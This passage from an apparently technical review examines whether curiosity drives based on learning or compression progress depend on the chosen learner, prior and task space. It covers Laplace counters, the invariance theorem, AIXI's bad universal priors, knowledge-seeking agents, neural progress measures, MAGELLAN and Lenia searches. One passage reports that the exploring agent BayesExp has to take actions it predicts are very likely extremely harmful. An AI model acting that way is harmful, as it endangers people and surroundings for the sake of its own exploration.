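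They did find a sign that explicit goals help. They transcribed what players said to themselves during the game, and children who stated goals in a larger share of their remarks also explored more successfully. The same wasn't true of adults. Stating a goal may help a child explore, or children who understand the game better may have more goals to state.

### Inherited goals

Experiments on people can't show that progress alone would give a mind things to pursue, because every participant already has inherited goals. People bring bodily needs, a language and years of other people's opinions about what is worth doing, and even an eight-month-old has visual preferences that evolution shaped. Evidence that people follow progress could still support using it as a general way to divide effort.

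The experiments also limit participants to a few options chosen in advance. Ten and colleagues offered four families of monsters, and the hide-and-seek game had three characters. Outside the laboratory, people have to think of possible activities before they can compare their progress on them. The samples are also narrow. The studies of infants and four-year-olds by Poli and colleagues used mostly white, middle-class children from a single Dutch city.

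Other people may influence how children divide their effort as well as which goals they have. *Dyadic Decisions About Effort* (2026) describes young children's persistence as a decision that caregivers help to guide. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) note in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity and learning* that a game, an adult or another child may also show learners how much they are improving, so they needn't work it out for themselves. A child who practises the piano because a teacher praised last week's improvement is following progress, but the teacher chose which improvement to mention.

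There is better evidence that the value of information extends across subjects. Oudeyer and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys gave up a little juice to learn how large a reward they would receive, though knowing didn't change the reward. In another experiment, people paid more for answers to trivia questions that made them more curious, and some of the brain areas active while they waited are also involved in evaluating material rewards. A brain that can compare knowledge with juice or money has part of what it needs to divide effort among very different goals. But these experiments offered single pieces of information, and none measured whether the monkeys or people were improving at anything.

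A stronger test of generality would have the same people pursue their own goals, a teacher's goals and arbitrary goals, all matched for difficulty and value. If progress affected effort similarly in every case, that would be good evidence for a rule that applies wherever goals come from. Ten and colleagues varied the instructions but kept the same four activities, so they ran only a small part of this test.

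## Whether the choice of learner and predictor decides what counts as progress

An agent that allocates its effort according to progress needs a learner to measure that progress, and two learners can give completely different measurements on the same data. A simple example is a string of 1,000 alternating digits (0101...).

Suppose two compressors each predict the next digit from what they have counted so far. One counts how often each symbol has occurred. The other counts what has followed a 0 and what has followed a 1. Both turn counts into probabilities with Laplace's rule:

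probability of a symbol = (times seen + 1) ÷ (total seen + 2).

The frequency counter's totals for 0s and 1s stay about equal, so it never predicts much better than chance. It needs about 1,005 bits to encode the whole string, slightly more than storing the digits as they are. The previous-digit counter soon learns that a 1 always follows a 0. It gives those 500 events probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which multiply to 1/501, so encoding them takes about 9 bits in total. The 499 cases of a 0 following a 1 take another 9 bits and the first digit takes 1, for a total of 19.

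An agent using the previous-digit counter can therefore make about 981 bits of compression progress on this string. An agent using the frequency counter makes none, so it has no more reason to study the string than to study coin tosses.

The previous-digit counter also misses some patterns. If the string repeats 0011, a 0 is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1, and so is a 1, so this counter can't compress it, while one that looks back two digits can compress it to almost nothing. Any counter that looks back a fixed number of digits will fail to compress some perfectly regular strings. Looking further back also slows learning, because the number of contexts doubles with each extra digit. A counter that looks back ten digits has to learn about 1,024 contexts from only 1,000 digits.

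### Why the invariance theorem is little help

Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a way out. By the invariance theorem, any two universal computers U and V have a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses the fact that a universal computer can run any program, including one that imitates the other computer. To run V's shortest program for x on U, you put an interpreter for V in front of it, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

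If the interpreter is 2,000 bits long, the difference is negligible for a billion bits of telescope data. But the interpreter is twice as long as the alternating string, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for data of that size.

The theorem also applies only to universal computers, and the frequency counter isn't one. No interpreter could make it detect alternation. It needs about a million bits to encode a million alternating digits, while the previous-digit counter needs 39, and the gap grows with the data.

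Another problem is that the theorem covers only the length of the shortest program, whereas an agent is rewarded for progress while it is still learning. Two universal compressors might find the regularities in a different order, and so send their agents to different places, even if their final compressed lengths differ by only a few bits.

Schaul, Pape and colleagues point out in *Coherence Progress* that a compressor that always finds the shortest program has nothing left to learn, so it can make no learning progress and earn no reward for it. The drive therefore needs an imperfect learner, and we can infer little about imperfect learners from invariance.

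### Separating the data from the learner

Schaul, Schmidhuber and colleagues divide compression progress into a part due to the data and a part due to the learner. They distinguish fixed compressors, which start afresh each time, from adaptive ones, which keep what they have learned. Pure learning progress is the reduction in the compressed size of old data when the compressor's settings improve. It needs no new observations, and they compare it to thinking through past experience.

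For the data's part, they measure how much two pieces of data have in common as

similarity(a, b) = length(a) + length(b) − length(a and b together),

where each length is the compressed length under a fixed compressor. The coherence of a history is the average similarity over the different ways of dividing it in two. Coherence progress is the amount by which coherence rises when a new observation arrives. If an agent keeps receiving the same incompressible 1,000-bit string, the second copy adds 500 bits of coherence, the third 250 and the fourth 125. Pure noise adds almost none, because it has nothing in common with the rest of the history.

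Schaul and colleagues tried the measure on Wikipedia articles about animals and films. In one test, they started with the article on humans and repeatedly added whichever article raised coherence most. The program picked the chimpanzee, the hippopotamus, the jaguar and the leopard, and never an empty or scrambled article, although both were available. In another test, the history started with only films, and a new film offered more coherence progress than a new animal. After a few animals were added, the two offered about the same. These choices look sensible, but Schaul and colleagues didn't compare them with human judgements.

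The division is useful for tracking resources, since a robot may need money to get new data and computing time to learn. But the resulting measure of interest still depends on the observer, because it depends on the compressor.

The line between the two parts also depends on how we describe the system. Suppose the previous-digit counter receives a second string of 1,000 alternating digits. It needs another 19 bits if it starts afresh, but only about 2 if it carries on from the first string, so the saving of about 17 bits seems to come from what it has learned. But a fixed compressor that receives both strings together needs 21 bits, compared with 38 for compressing them separately, and the same 17 bits count as similarity in the data. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat an ordinary file compressor as adaptive or fixed, depending on whether its dictionary keeps changing.

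### Forecasting progress from past progress

An agent also has to guess where it will make progress next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber work out how much this guess depends on the agent's assumptions about the world.

A string's complexity profile is a curve that gives the length of the shortest program able to print the string within each time limit. With very little time, the only program that works contains the whole string. As the limit rises, shorter but slower programs become possible, and the curve drops each time until it reaches the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Each drop is compression progress that the learner makes by using more computation.

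The string is the agent's compressed history with a new object appended. The object might be random relative to the history, have a pattern of its own, or reveal something about the history. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the last case the most interesting. For example, a bilingual dictionary might help an agent compress foreign-language pages it has already stored.

Stagnation length measures how far the search has gone since the last drop in description length. The proofs divide each description into a model and the details the model leaves open, and measure stagnation length in bits. Suppose the best description so far has a 200-bit model and 130 bits of details, for a total of 330 bits, and the search has since covered all models of up to 230 bits without finding anything better. The stagnation length is then 230 − 200 = 30 bits. A larger model could still save at most roughly 330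 − 230 = 100 bits.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two of the three priors they study,

chance of another drop ≈ 2^(−stagnation length).

Each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance, so after 30 bits it is about one in a billion, although the proof allows an extra factor that grows as a power of the string's length.

The three priors describe different ways in which the world might produce strings. Under the length prior, someone types random bits, so all strings of the same length are equally likely. Under the algorithmic prior, someone types a random program and the string is its output, which makes strings with short programs more likely. The Speed Prior also penalises long computations. With 100 bits between the cutoff and the best total, the forecasts are as follows:

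| Prior | Chance of another drop | Expected saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Halves with each bit of stagnation | About 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | About 99 times as high as under the length prior | About 50 bits |
| Speed | Almost zero | About 50 bits |

Under the algorithmic prior, another drop is 99 times as likely and saves 25 times as much, so expected progress is about 2,475 times as high as under the length prior. This is because the number of strings halves with each extra bit of hidden saving, so large savings are rare under the length prior. The algorithmic prior doubles a string's probability for each bit saved, which offsets the halving and makes large and small savings about equally likely.

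The ratio is large, but after a long stagnation both numbers in it are tiny, so the agent should still look elsewhere under either prior. The choice of prior matters more when the last drop was recent, or when the other objects are no better than the stagnant one.

The near-zero forecast under the Speed Prior comes partly from how the proofs convert model size into running time. They use the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps that any halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any computable function, so one more bit of model can mean a vastly longer computation, to which the Speed Prior assigns almost no probability.

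Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also tested the forecasts on running times that real computers can manage. They ran every program up to a certain size in three very different systems, for at most 100,000 steps each:

- 2-Tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite a row of letters by simple rules (about 120 million programs);
- Rule 110, in which each cell in a row turns on or off according to itself and its two neighbours (about 34 million);
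- Brainfuck, a programming language with very few instructions (about 2.3 billion).

In all three, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the time since the last drop increased. Recent progress was an especially good sign of more to come under the algorithmic prior. The Speed Prior gave less pessimistic estimates than in the theory, most noticeably in Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. These results are good evidence that the general pattern doesn't depend on one kind of computer. But the programs were too short to test the figure of 2,475. In Rule 110 they had at most 25 bits, so there was never a 100-bit gap to close.

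In the theory, the forecast depends mainly on how recent the last drop was and hardly at all on the size or number of past drops. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity instead chooses activities by the size of their recent progress.

The theorems describe the best possible compressor at each level of effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to this limit, but the frequency counter is far from it. The counter stagnates throughout the alternating string, so an agent that relied on its record would conclude that the string has no pattern, even though a very short program could print it. A bounded learner can therefore stagnate because of its own limits as well as because of the data.

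Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that their exact results depend on the prior and say this needs more study. They expect the whole history of progress to matter in structured subjects such as weather or biology, where each discovery tends to reveal more puzzles, but none of their three priors makes the whole history matter. They also suggest that an experienced agent would develop different priors for different material, expecting more progress from a mathematical proof than from a noisy recording. Two agents with different pasts could then make different forecasts from the same record of progress.

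### Universal priors that mislead

For an observer that only predicts, the choice of prior largely stops mattering in the long run if the prior is general enough. A universal prior gives every computable possibility some probability. An observer that uses one makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and the limit is a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the computer used to define the prior and the complexity changes this limit only by a constant.

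An agent that acts has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing universal priors that make it behave very badly.

One of them, the dogmatic prior, can keep AIXI following almost any routine, such as "always turn left". The prior assigns a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of possible worlds as long as the agent follows the routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The usual mixture gets a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

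As long as AIXI turns left, both parts predict the same observations, so nothing it observes can change its roughly 99% credence that turning right would be a disaster. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so turning right has an expected value of less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps turning left unless the expected value of doing so falls to 0.01 or below.

In a game that rewards correct predictions of binary digits, the dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a routine that predicts only a third of the digits correctly, while random guessing would get about half right. The exception is an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, because the prospect of later penalties doesn't affect it.

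Another construction, the indifference prior, uses a computer on which every program begins with random bits that scramble the agent's actions. AIXI then expects its actions to make no difference to the results for as many steps as there are random bits, so if its lifetime is no longer than that, all behaviour is equally good.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these computers are unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Requiring that computers be able to imitate each other with short interpreters would not work, because with ε at 0.01 the dogmatic computer needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. A constant of 7 bits would be trivial in the invariance theorem, but each bit halves a probability, so it makes one set of worlds over a hundred times less likely. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural universal computers by how easily they simulate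 one another, but he found that no stable set of weights over all of them exists.

These theorems concern agents with outside rewards, so they don't apply directly to agents rewarded for progress. But the problem arises because AIXI chooses its own data and can avoid whatever would correct it. A curious agent also chooses its own data, so if its prior implies there is little to learn outside its present routine, it may not explore further.

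### Agents that seek only knowledge

Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration. Laurent Orseau's 2011 knowledge-seeking agent is the purest version of this idea. Like AIXI, it considers all computable environments, but it has no outside reward and tries only to learn which environment it is in.

Such an agent wouldn't react to the dogmatic prior as AIXI does. It loses nothing by forgoing reward, and it could learn whether the threat is real by turning right. If it is 99% certain that the threat is real, it can expect to gain up to about 0.08 bits of information from finding out.

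Even with an ideal learner, the designer has to decide what counts as knowledge. Orseau's early agents sought entropy, preferring observations to which their mixture of environments assigned low probability. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that seeks information gain instead. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two goals are the same if every environment is deterministic, but noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent.

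*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, shows the difference on a small grid where a tile beside the starting position produces random observations. Two kinds of entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the tile indefinitely, while the agent that sought information gain ignored it.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, meaning that their choices eventually become as good as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. This is probably the best theoretical support for a drive that doesn't depend on the learner's starting assumptions. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and it relies on a mixture over all computable environments, which no real machine can calculate.

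Thorough exploration can also be dangerous. Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration, approaches the best possible average performance no matter which universal computer defines its prior. Leike and Hutter say that to do so, it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Schmidhuber's assumption that the world is benign enough for curiosity would have to hold for these actions too.

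### Comparing measures of progress in neural networks

Practical systems use neural networks. Between 2017 and 2019, three groups compared different rewards, inputs or learners while keeping much of the rest the same.

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, let a bandit algorithm choose which task a network practised next. The reward was a measure of progress divided by the time the example took to process. They tested several measures, including these:

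- prediction gain, the fall in error on an example after the network trains on it;
- self-prediction gain, the fall in error on a fresh example from the same task;
- gradient prediction gain, an estimate of prediction gain from how strongly the example pushes on the network's weights;
- complexity gain, the increase in the information stored in the weights, which they estimated either directly or from a gradient.

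Prediction gain has a bias that brings back part of the noisy TV problem. Suppose a network correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, then trains on a toss that lands heads and raises its estimate to 0.6. Its loss on that toss falls from 1 bit to 0.74, so prediction gain records 0.26 bits of progress. But its average loss on a fresh toss rises to 1.03 bits, so the network has become slightly worse. Graves and colleagues show that, for small training steps, expected prediction gain equals true progress plus a term for how much a task's examples differ in their effect on the weights. If two tasks yield equal progress, prediction gain is therefore higher for the one whose examples differ more. Self-prediction gain avoids this bias but fluctuates more.

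Their main tests were copying a sequence a given number of times, with 169 combinations of length and repeats, and answering 20 kinds of simple question about short stories. They compared each measure with choosing tasks at random:

| Measure | Training method | Copying | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | Standard | Somewhat faster | Clearly better |
| Self-prediction gain | Standard | Somewhat faster | Better, by less |
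| Gradient prediction gain | Standard | Much worse | No better, or worse |
| Complexity gain, direct | Variational | About the same | Poor |
| Complexity gain, from gradient | Variational | About twice as fast | Faster at first, then slightly worse |

Variational training keeps a range of possible values for each weight rather than a single value, which makes it possible to measure how much information the weights contain. Graves and colleagues tested each measure with only one of the training methods, so their results can't fully separate the effect of the measure from that of the learner. The results do show that different measures of "progress" can lead a network to practise differently, and that some work worse than choosing at random, which Graves and colleagues describe as surprisingly strong. *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning* (2019) adopted prediction gain as its progress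 reward because of these results.

### What the predictor sees

Burda and colleagues varied the predictor's inputs, comparing raw pixels with three encodings of the screen. They rewarded agents for prediction error, not progress, so their results bear on the predictor more than on the drive. One encoding came from a fixed random network, and another from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The third came from an inverse dynamics model, a network that learns to infer from two successive frames which action the agent took between them.

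Each encoding omits or plays down some events. Inverse dynamics tends to keep what the agent controls directly and may discard the rest. In a driving game, for example, it could keep the position of the player's car and lose the traffic lights. The agent would then get no reward for learning when the lights change.

Agents using inverse dynamics outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents using random features. In a direct comparison, inverse dynamics did better than random features in 55% of the games. These differences are small, and since the agents never received the game score as a reward, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that they learned more.

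The encodings differed more when agents moved to new surroundings. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved them to other levels. Agents using either encoding benefited from their earlier training on a level with similar colours, but only those using inverse dynamics benefited on a level set at night. They regard this result as preliminary because they tried only two pairs of levels.

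They also note that a weak learner can cause the noisy TV problem without any real randomness, as with the robot that runs into a wall.

Later work gave inverse dynamics a larger role. In the curiosity system that Burda and colleagues built on, the encoder was used only to calculate the reward. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses the same encoder for the agent's model of the world and also trains it to make the next state predictable. An encoder trained this way can collapse by giving every scene the same code, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Requiring that the agent's action can be inferred from the code prevents this. A designer who trains an encoder for predictability therefore has to add some rule about what information it must keep.

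### Learners that adjust their own learning rates

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* and also changed the learner. An agent repeatedly chose which of several numbers to observe, and a separate simple predictor tracked each one. In the basic test, two numbers varied randomly around a fixed average, one drifted slowly, and one never changed. A sensible agent would spend most of its time on the drifting number, because only that number keeps providing something new to learn.

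A predictor here moves its estimate towards each new observation by a fraction of the error, called the step size. One type had a fixed step size, and the other used Autostep, which raises the step size when successive errors tend to have the same sign and lowers it when the sign keeps changing. An estimate that has been too low ten times in a row is probably lagging behind a real change, whereas one that alternates between too high and too low is probably responding to noise. Linke and colleagues call predictors that regulate themselves in this way introspective.

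One of the rewards was simply the amount by which the estimate moved:

reward = step size × size of the error.

Suppose an agent predicts a noisy number with a typical error of 1. With a fixed step size of 0.25, it receives a reward of about 0.25 every time it looks, forever. If Autostep has reduced the step size to 0.001, the reward is about 0.001, which is too small to keep the agent looking. The reward formula is the same in both cases, but the noisy TV problem occurs only with the fixed step size.

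Linke and colleagues found that, across their tests, introspective predictors combined with simple rewards for the amount of learning were the most reliable and the easiest to tune. Rewards that required improvement could do worse when the targets kept changing. A predictor following a drifting number may be learning constantly just to keep its error from rising, so rewarding only falling error can leave this learning unrewarded.

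Linke and colleagues conclude that the predictor should deal with noise, so that the reward doesn't have to make up for poor learning. The later Curiosity-Critic took the opposite approach and trained a second network to estimate how much error was unavoidable. Both approaches can work, but each needs some part of the system to distinguish noise from patterns it hasn't yet learned. Linke and colleagues also point out that information gain depends on which kinds of model a learner can represent, so a better reward can't help it learn a pattern that those models can't capture.

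Their test had only one situation and very simple predictors, so they could try more than 50,000 combinations of settings, with 200 runs of each. To compare the rewards at their best, they picked the settings that gave the lowest error against the true averages, which the agents could not observe. The agents had no outside reward, but the researchers still needed an outside measure of success to tune them.

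## Whether the task space decides what can be discovered

An agent can make progress only on tasks that its task space can express. The Playground robot could sense whether a toy was swinging but not how far, so no measure of progress could have led it to practise making a toy swing higher.

Most agents have too many possible goals to measure progress on each one separately, so they group goals that seem alike and pool the results. Two agents with the same goals but different groups can therefore record different amounts of progress and practise different things. Better grouping helps an agent choose among its existing goals but doesn't give it new ones.

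### How a bad grouping hides progress

Suppose a robot keeps a single record for "kitchen tasks", which consist of stacking plates and pouring water. It attempts both equally often.

| Task | Earlier success | Recent success | Absolute learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking plates | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Pouring water | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Both, pooled | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

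The robot is learning one task and forgetting the other, so it should return to both if it follows absolute learning progress. But it pools the records of the two tasks before taking the absolute value, so the changes cancel out and it turns to something else.

Averaging over a large group of goals can also hide progress. If a group contains one learnable goal and 99 impossible ones, mastering the learnable goal raises the group's average success rate by only one percentage point.

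A pooled record can also show progress where there is none, as happened with the robot that closed its eyes in front of the television. Suppose a robot's success rate stays at 90% on an easy task and 10% on a hard one. If it raises the easy task's share of its attempts from half to three-quarters, its overall success rate rises from 50% to 70% without any learning.

### A task space learned from images

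Engineers usually defined the task spaces of early goal-setting robots, for example as a list of object positions. In *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018) tested whether a robot could learn a usable task space from images, and whether choosing goals by learning progress would then help.

The researchers simulated an arm with seven joints and two balls. The arm could grasp and move one ball but had no control over the other, which moved at random. Before the arm did anything, they trained a network on images of the balls in many positions to compress each image into ten numbers. They grouped these numbers into five pairs, and each goal was a target value for one pair.

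They compared two such networks. One was trained with a penalty that encouraged the numbers to vary independently. In that network, one pair of numbers came to represent the position of the movable ball and another pair the position of the wandering ball, while the rest represented almost nothing. In the other network, the numbers mixed information about the two balls.

The agent chose a pair in proportion to recent progress 90% of the time and at random otherwise. It measured progress on each attempt as

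progress = distance from the goal to an earlier result − distance from the goal to the new result,

where the earlier result came from the attempt with the most similar goal. The researchers scored the agent by how many of 900 squares the movable ball reached, over 20 runs of 10,000 attempts each.

When the network represented each ball with separate numbers, the agent explored as well as one given the true ball positions. Progress was high only for the pair of numbers that represented the movable ball, so the agent concentrated on that ball without being told which one it could move. When the network mixed the balls in the same numbers, choosing pairs by progress made exploration worse than setting goals for all ten numbers at once.

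In the mixed space, a number might be the sum of the two balls' positions. If the agent aims for a certain value and the wandering ball happens to move the right way, the agent records a success and remembers the arm movement it made, even though the arm touched nothing. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues found that in this space, measured progress drifted at random for every pair, and the agent kept repeating movements that had no effect.

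These results show how much a progress measure depends on how the task space divides up the world. They provide less evidence about how to get a good division, because the researchers used only one trained network of each kind. The separation was also partly due to the scene, since the balls differed in size and the network tended to learn the position of the larger one first. The researchers also grouped the numbers in pairs, which suits objects that move in two dimensions. They acknowledge that one often doesn't know in advance how many numbers belong together.

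### How MAGELLAN estimates progress

Goals described in language are harder to group, because there can be millions of them and they don't lie along a few simple dimensions. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Gaven, Carta and colleagues replace fixed groups with a language model that learns to predict its own success.

The agent uses Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. The researchers train two versions of it, one to act and one to estimate how likely the first is to succeed. The method works as follows:

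1. The estimator reads a goal, which consists of an instruction and a description of the scene, and outputs a probability of success.
2. The agent attempts goals, and the estimator trains on the results of the 5,000 most recent attempts.
3. The program stores earlier versions of the estimator, going back 100 updates.
4. For any goal, absolute learning progress = |present estimate − estimate from the oldest stored version|.
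5. The agent chooses goals with probability proportional to this figure. It also chooses some at random, starting with all of them and falling to 20%.

The estimator generalises across goals, so it doesn't need a separate record for each one. After the agent learns to grow carrots, the estimate for growing tomatoes can rise too, which counts as progress on tomatoes before the agent has tried them. With fixed groups of goals, progress in one group can't raise the estimates in another, and all goals within a group are treated as equally promising.

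One weakness of the method is that its formula counts any change in the estimate as progress, including the correction of a mistake. Before training, the estimator gave every goal a success probability of around 50%. When it learns that a goal is impossible, its estimate falls towards zero, and the formula counts this as up to 50 percentage points of progress even though the agent's ability hasn't changed. Choosing goals at random early in training probably reduces this error.

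### Little-Zoo and its goals

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world they built for the purpose. It contains water and six kinds each of furniture, plants, herbivores and carnivores. A goal combines an instruction to grasp or grow one of these 25 things with a scene of four objects, so there are 2 × 25⁵ goals, or about 19.5 million.

The agent grows a plant by carrying water to a seed. To grow a herbivore, it must first grow a plant and then carry it to a baby herbivore. Growing a carnivore requires all of these steps, plus carrying the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Grasping takes at least two actions and growing a carnivore at least ten, and the agent may take about 50% more than the minimum.

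In the full set, 92% of goals are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion if the scene contains no water, and it can never grow a desk. Random exploration took too long to find the possible goals, so the researchers drew a smaller set of 25,000 goals for the main experiment. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores.

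They compared MAGELLAN with four other ways of estimating absolute learning progress ("EK" stands for expert knowledge):

| Method | Keeps a record for | Measures success by |
|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Each goal | Pausing training to test the agent |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Each expert group | Pausing training to test the agent |
| Online-ALP | Each goal | Watching ordinary practice |
| EK-Online-ALP | Each expert group | Watching ordinary practice |

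The expert groups were the four families of possible goals, plus a fifth group for all impossible goals. Gaven and colleagues say that the methods using these groups would have failed completely if each family had also included its impossible goals, for example if one group had held every instruction to grow a carnivore, even in scenes where that was impossible. This is the problem of one learnable goal among 99 impossible ones. The expert therefore had to know which goals were achievable as well as which were similar.

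### What MAGELLAN achieved

Each method had eight runs of 500,000 attempts. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in all four families. Online-ALP never mastered carnivores. It kept up to 100 results per goal, but 500,000 attempts spread over 25,000 goals average only 20 per goal. Choosing goals at random also did worse than MAGELLAN. The researchers left out the two methods that pause for tests because they would have needed too much computation.

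EK-Online-ALP still learned faster than MAGELLAN. When EK-Online-ALP explored at random, it picked one of the five groups, so it chose carnivores a fifth of the time. MAGELLAN picked one of the 25,000 goals, so only about one in a thousand of its random choices was a carnivore goal. MAGELLAN can generalise from a success only after it has come across one.

The researchers also tested the estimates on goals the agent had never practised. MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the expert groups and 53 for Online-ALP, which predicted failure on every new goal. Carnivores were the hardest to predict, with errors of 30 points for MAGELLAN and 28 for the expert groups.

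In another experiment, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones from the same families partway through training. When the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN did about as well afterwards as the method with expert groups. When the agent had stopped making progress on any goal, the method with expert groups found the next learnable family sooner than MAGELLAN did.

In a separate test of accuracy with up to 100,000 goals, MAGELLAN's estimates were about as accurate as those from expert groups, and it needed no extra attempts for testing. This result is less convincing than it looks because the researchers averaged MAGELLAN's estimates over each expert group before checking them, so an overestimate for one goal could cancel an underestimate for another, as happened with the plates and the water.

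Freezing the estimator's language model gave the most informative result. Only a small network on top of it could then learn, and the agent got no further than growing plants. Two versions in which the actor and the estimator shared their trained parts got as far as herbivores. Only the version with separate trained parts mastered everything.

Before training, the language model's internal representation of the goals had no visible structure that matched the families, even though a language model might be expected to know already that growing a carrot resembles growing a tomato. After training, the possible goals had formed clusters by family, and many of the impossible ones had formed clusters according to what was missing from the scene, such as water. The model's knowledge of language may have helped it learn this grouping, but it also needed to learn from the agent's own successes and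 failures.

### What MAGELLAN takes as given

Gaven and colleagues state the final aim as an average:

aim = average probability of success over all goals in a given set.

Learning progress is a means to this end. The researchers supply the set of goals and a yes-or-no test for whether the agent has achieved a given goal in a given situation. The agent can't add a goal to the set or decide that a different result would have been more interesting.

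The score also depends on how the goals are averaged. If every goal counts equally, the score can't exceed 20%, because 80% of the goals are impossible, and mastering every carnivore adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. In their main comparison, the researchers gave the four families equal weight, so about 30 carnivore goals counted as much as 4,000 grasping goals. This weighting is a sensible way to check whether the agent has learned the hardest skill, but it reflects the researchers' view of what was worth learning.

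The researchers also built hidden families of goals into Little-Zoo, based on common sense, to test whether the agent could generalise between similar goals. A language model is well suited to such a world. It might have more trouble where similar descriptions refer to tasks that require very different skills, and the researchers advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

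Even so, MAGELLAN spares the designer a large part of the work. Nobody had to sort the 25,000 goals into families or mark the impossible ones, and the agent still mastered all four families. This bears on the sceptical argument because it removes one way designers influence what an agent learns. But designers still choose the set of goals and the test of success, which determine what the agent can try to do.

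### Several descriptions of the same patterns

Some researchers have tried to let the task space grow. Much of this work uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update their values based on nearby cells. In Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, cells can take any value from 0 to 1, and some of the patterns look like swimming microbes.

The search programs set their own goals, each of which is a description of a pattern. A program picks a target description, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, changes that run's settings slightly and tries again. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025) describes the aim as maximising diversity in a space that summarises the observations, so the result depends on what the summary includes.

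In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) tested this by running the same search with five fixed descriptions. Three used hand-made measures of texture, outline or cell activity, and two came from networks trained on Lenia patterns. Each search found patterns that varied greatly by its own description but little by the others. The researchers had designed one description to capture texture in general, but the search that used it found only vertical stripes, at every possible spacing.

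Their alternative, HOLMES, builds new descriptions as it goes. It starts with one small network that learns to describe the patterns found so far. When that network's error stops falling, HOLMES freezes it, sorts its patterns into two clusters and gives each cluster its own new network. After 11 splits it had 23 networks, and the 12 at the ends of the branches supplied the goals. The task space therefore expands when learning progress stops, but progress doesn't guide the choice of goals, because HOLMES picks among the 12 networks at random or according to a user's scores.

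Over 5,000 runs, a search with a single learning network found a wide variety of compact, creature-like patterns but little variety in the stripes and spirals that spread across the grid. The network's description of patterns had almost stopped changing after 200 patterns. HOLMES found more variety in both types than random search did. A simulated user who preferred one type could increase its variety further by giving about six scores after each split.

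HOLMES's goals described only the final image of each run, so movement could never be a goal. Yet when the researchers extended the search by 10,000 runs, they found fluid-like structures that emitted other patterns. As far as they knew, nobody had seen such structures in two-dimensional Lenia. A search can therefore produce things that its task space can't express. But the program couldn't identify this behaviour as a discovery or look for more of it, and people found it by looking through the results.

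### Goals in words and discoveries by accident

Language offers a much larger space of descriptions. In *Expedition & Expansion* (2025), Khajehabdollahi, Hamon and colleagues explored Flow Lenia, a version of Lenia in which the total amount of matter stays constant. Their program mostly made small changes to the most unusual patterns it had found. Every 50 steps, a model that handles both images and text took some of the results as input and generated a new goal in words, such as a jellyfish with trailing tentacles. The program then used that step to try to produce a matching pattern.

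These expeditions made up only 179 of 10,000 steps, but the patterns they produced and their descendants formed 42% of the final collection. The expected share was about 5% if descent were random. The collection was also more varied than one built without expeditions, even when measured with an image model that the search hadn't used.

The comparison favours the method, however, because it counts each expedition as one step. An expedition ran 350 rounds of optimisation with 16 candidates per round, or 5,600 simulations, and took about three minutes, compared with one second for an ordinary step. The search without expeditions might have found more if given the same computing time, although it had largely stopped finding new variety after about 3,000 steps.

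Khajehabdollahi and colleagues accept that the choice of description limits what a search can find, and they chose one meant to match human perception. They report that the proposed goals changed little in character during a run. They suggest using learning progress to adapt the goals, but haven't tested this idea.

In other searches, people choose how to describe the results. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, used seven measures of a whole simulated world, including the size of its compressed video file as a rough stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. They divided the space of possible results into bins, and their program reached 576 of them, compared with 205 for random search. They recommend a cycle in which people choose measures that seem likely to indicate something interesting, inspect the results and then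 design the next search.

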